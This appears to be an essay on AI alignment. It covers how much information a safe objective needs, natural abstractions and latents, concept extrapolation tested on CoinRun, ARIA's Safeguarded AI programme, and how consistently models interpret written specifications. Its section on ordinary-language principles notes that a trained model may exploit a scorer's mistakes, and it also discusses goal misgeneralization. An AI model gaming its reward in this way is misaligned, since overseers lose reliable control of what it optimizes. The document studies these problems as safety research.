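In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a fixed objective would need to be safe if it scores only outcomes and not the actions that led to them. They compare two robots built with no such information. One has random controls, so it falls over and does no harm. The other is highly capable and optimizes a random objective, so it might rearrange the world in ways that leave nothing people value.

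Let $\bar V$ be the best expected value, by the designer's standards, that a capable agent can achieve with an objective unrelated to those standards, and let $\bar\sigma$ measure how much the result varies. Choose a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between this poor result and the harmless one. Let $p$ be the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent aiming for a particular outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. An objective that reaches the threshold must then carry at least

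$$\frac{1}{p}\left(V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right), \qquad q=\bar V+\frac{\bar\sigma}{2},$$

bits of information about what the designer wants.

If $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $q = 0.001$ and $p$ is one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. They suggest that specifying a single acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first ones were out of reach. The theorem does not establish these figures, which are guesses about its inputs.

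The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People's concepts don't work this way, since someone who has sat on one kitchen chair knows a good deal about the next. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version, in which outcomes come in groups whose members all have the same value. They argue that this barely lowers the bound, because a group may be as hard to reach as any single member. That is true if a group's members are either all reachable or all unreachable. But suppose that a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being reachable. The agent then has about a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one of them, and the bound falls from four million bits to about six. Six bits might still be far too few, since the theorem gives only a minimum. But how much a designer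 has to specify depends heavily on whether the agent already groups outcomes in roughly the way people do.

A third result concerns agents that optimize less hard. The agent starts from a policy chosen without any information and is penalized for moving away from it. If some of the policies that look equally good without information are actually better than others, then for any number of bits there is some objective and some strength of penalty with which the agent does better than its starting policy. Developers use a similar penalty to keep a language model close to its pretrained version. A purchasing agent that stayed close to the dealer's past orders could add up degrees without ordering a hundred crates. But the theorem only shows that a suitable penalty exists, and someone would still have to find it.

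### Pointing to trees without drawing a line

Wentworth, who proposed the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis, denies that a concept must settle every borderline case. He holds that "tree" refers to a precise *generative model*, a probabilistic description of how the things people see as trees come about. Such a model can have exact parameters without drawing a sharp boundary between trees and other things.

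For example, suppose that dining chairs have seats around 45 centimetres high and bar stools around 75, each with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, and that the two are equally common. A seat at 60 centimetres is then as likely to belong to a stool as to a chair. Somebody who knew both averages and both spreads perfectly still couldn't tell which it belonged to, but on Wentworth's view nothing would be missing from their concept of a chair.

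Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. A *latent* is a variable that an agent uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latents. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

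$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda), \qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

The first condition, mediation, is that the two observations are independent once $\Lambda$ is known. The second, redundancy, is that either observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$. The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions. One can measure it in any fairly large portion of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one portion reveal almost nothing about those of a distant one.

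The theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob might use that also satisfies mediation. The idea of the proof is that Bob's latent must capture everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common. Both observations contain Alice's latent, so Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, so a latent that he can always recover must be recoverable from each of them.

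This gives Wentworth's view some mathematical support, but mainly for concepts that resemble temperature. Natural latents do not always exist. Wentworth and Lorell discuss a gas, a biased die and the slowly changing part of a random process, but do not show that *tree* or *human* qualifies. They note instead that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies have done most of the sorting before they hear the word. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, so Alice and Bob still have to find out which of their words correspond.

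The theorem is robust to small errors, but an error that is small on average can be large in particular cases. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. Every bias of the coin is equally likely beforehand. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about which side won the first is only 0.058 bits, so the coin's bias determines the winning side to within about 0.12 bits. But nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half, for which it approaches one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If an agent were sent to buy coins that favour heads, and nearly fair coins were the cheapest, it could end up buying the coins for which the uncertainty is greatest.

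Rare cases have the same effect. Suppose one in a thousand callers to a help line is an emulated human, and Bob's concepts leave it completely open whether Alice would call such a caller human. That uncertainty adds only 0.001 bits to the error, and it adds nothing if Alice and Bob both give emulated callers a probability of zero.

### Objections to natural abstractions

One critic asked Wentworth whether an acorn, a fallen tree or a log stripped of its bark is a tree. The critic thought the same person might answer differently if their history had been different, and saw no reason to treat the two answers as approximations to one real concept. The person might be using two related concepts. Wentworth replied that splitting the concept would make predictions worse, because people can learn about trees by examining logs.

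Wentworth's reply works well for logs but less well for Jackman's islander Edwin, whose verdict on the plane depended on where he first saw it. Both versions of Edwin know the same facts, so neither makes better predictions than the other. Wentworth also says the real target is the pattern towards which people revise their concepts as they learn more. But the two Edwins have no factual disagreement that further learning could resolve.

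Another critic accepted that natural abstractions might exist but doubted that they would make an agent safe. Different training data would slightly shift the position and shape of a learned cluster. These shifts could change what the agent does in cases near the cluster's edge, where the critic suspected most of the danger lies. Wentworth answered that words refer to clusters and that definitions represent them poorly. The critic replied, with some justification, that this does not explain why the edge cases would not matter.

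The critic also suspected that the edge is large when a concept has many dimensions, and a simple calculation supports this. In a ball-shaped region, the outer 5% of the radius contains 14% of the volume in three dimensions and over 99% in a hundred. People rarely meet doubtful chairs because real chairs cluster near the middle of their region, but an agent that searches through every design it could build is not limited to those typical chairs.

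How much borderline cases matter also depends on the instruction. An agent that makes chairs can avoid them by building only designs that the cautious extension of the concept accepts. An agent that protects humans can't avoid them, because embryos and patients whose brains have stopped working already exist. It could use the generous extension and protect everyone who might be human. This is easy for a forklift that only has to stop, but in a crowded hospital, a patient who is a doubtful case may take the bed that a clear case needs.

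The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that the world itself doesn't make agents converge on the same concepts. It describes a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels, each black or white. One player scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, and the other for a white rim and a black middle. If both players have to keep their programs short, the concept "top half" is useful to the first and "rim" to the second. The players have the same senses, world and limitations, so only their goals can explain the difference.

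A defender of the hypothesis accepted that such failures would count against it, but only for agents with fairly general abilities. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, yet they developed concepts of both as they became more capable. The pixel game is also a weak counterexample because it starts from a random pattern each time, so no part of the grid can be used to predict another and there is no natural grouping to find. By contrast, even an agent that never sits down would need something like the concept *chair* to predict where people will sit.

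This reply makes it plausible that a capable agent would have most of our concepts available. It is less helpful when *human* means those the agent ought to protect, because an agent might predict perfectly whom each person would protect and find that people disagree.

### Asking which reading is right

When several interpretations of a concept fit an agent's past experience, the agent could identify them and ask a human to choose. Armstrong calls the wider task of safely extending concepts to new situations *concept extrapolation* and proposes it as the remedy for model splintering. The best-documented test used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, getting the coin and reaching the end earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that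 agents trained this way tend to run to the end even when the coin is somewhere else.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) to an agent in *CoinRun*. The agent first trained on the usual levels, then spent the first 50 time steps in each of 50 new levels without reward. In these new levels, the coin could be anywhere. By comparing the new images with the old rewards, the algorithm produced two candidate goals, the coin and the right-hand end. A human looked at one picture for each goal and picked the right one, which supplied one bit of information. The agent then trained on new levels using its own estimate of that goal. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels.

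| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a human chose the goal | 71.70% |

The improvement was modest, and the ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Unlike the standard agent, it also got extra practice in the new levels. Armstrong and colleagues gave no score for an agent rewarded for the coin in those levels, so one can't tell how much of the possible improvement they achieved. ACE is proprietary, and two of the five authors, including Armstrong, worked for Aligned AI, the company behind it. The team described the result as a first step and left the task of building an agent that could choose the right goal by itself to later papers.

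Averaging the two goals worked fairly well because the agent could often achieve both by picking up the coin on its way to the end. In the shop, however, money spent on crates can't also be spent on chairs. If crates count as chairs on one reading but not on the other, buying crates scores an average of 50 and buying chairs scores 10, so the agent buys crates.

More varied training may be simpler than generating candidate readings when the designer knows what will vary. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. When the designer can't foresee the variation, generating candidate readings looks more promising. But CoinRun is a very easy case for that approach, because it has two clearly defined readings and the human already knows which one is right. If ACE produced one reading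 of "human" that covered emulated people and one that did not, the person looking at the two pictures might not know which to choose.

### Choosing problems whose terms can be fixed

A designer can avoid vague words by working only on problems that do not need them. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, now partly takes this approach in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's original plan, published in early 2024, was to deploy powerful AI in safety-critical fields through a "gatekeeper" that would provide mathematical guarantees.

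The programme has changed since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had dropped plans to fund specialized machine learning because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. His successor, Nora Ammann, set out the new plan in May 2026. She explains in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

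Category theory is central to the new plan. Engineers describe systems with differential equations, circuit diagrams, random processes and many other tools, and the programme aims to give them one framework for combining all of these. Ammann is betting that category theory can supply it, because all these descriptions are diagrams of objects and the relations between them. Composition works well for joining models of parts into a model of the whole, and using it this way doesn't require anyone to define *chair* or *human* by arrows.

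A specification in this framework might limit how much a system adds to the risk of harm:

$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{the system acts}) \le \Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{nothing is done})+\varepsilon.$$

A proof can establish this inequality for a given model, but somebody must first decide which events count as harm. In cybersecurity, engineers can often define harm exactly, for example as a message passing a firewall without meeting a listed rule. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page includes a funding call for proofs under clearly stated assumptions about attackers, and a separate team will try to break each system.

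There is good evidence that this can work. In an earlier American military programme, software components with mathematical proofs of their security withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann recognizes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check. ARIA attributes the narrowing of its own programme to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not to difficulty formalizing vague words, so the change does not show how much could be specified.

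Some of the longer-term applications that Ammann lists, such as robots that work among people and systems for hospital triage, would again depend on vague words. For a robot, a designer can sometimes substitute a cautious rule, such as "stop if there is anything in your path that is not on the map". This rule covers an unconscious worker, an emulated person in a mechanical body and a fallen box, so no one has to decide which of them is human. Triage has no such substitute, because treating every doubtful case as urgent would defeat its purpose.

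### Leaving the words in ordinary language

Developers of language models increasingly state principles and rules in ordinary language instead of formulas. They publish these as constitutions and model specifications and rely on a trained model to interpret them. The model can take context into account in a way that a formula cannot. A model asked to spend 100 on chairs for a dinner party would probably see that the host did not want a hundred crates, even though no rule mentioned crates.

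The evidence on how consistently models interpret such documents is still thin but gives some cause for concern. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested models on 300,000 scenarios in which two values conflict. In over 220,000 of them, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and in more than 70,000 most of the models diverged substantially. High disagreement tended to coincide with problems in OpenAI's published specification. On their own, these counts overstate the difficulty, because the researchers designed the scenarios to be hard, and models from different developers are meant to follow different documents. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a more telling finding from the same research, that contradictions and ambiguities also appeared among models trained on a single specification. It adds that where principles conflict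 or leave gaps, the outcome depends on the judgment of the people who rate a model's answers and on the training algorithm.

These tests concern conflicts between values, such as honesty and kindness, not whether a particular being is human. A model could be consistent about one and inconsistent about the other. Some inconsistency would also be no worse than that of McCloskey and Glucksberg's students, who often changed their answers about borderline items.

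Writing principles in ordinary language does not remove the problem of optimization either. Developers often train a model by having another model score its answers against the written principles. Those scores become the objective, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, just as the purchasing agent exploited the degree of a crate. Marklund and colleagues explicitly state that their results cover objectives derived from a constitution. The risk is smaller when a model reads an instruction and acts on it once than when an agent can try thousands of plans and keep the one that the interpreter scores highest.

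A designer could combine the two approaches, using proofs for the parts of a system that have exact terms and a language model for the rest. In a triage system, one could prove that no patient's record gets lost and that the most urgent case always comes first. The second proof would rely on the language model's judgement of how urgent each case is.
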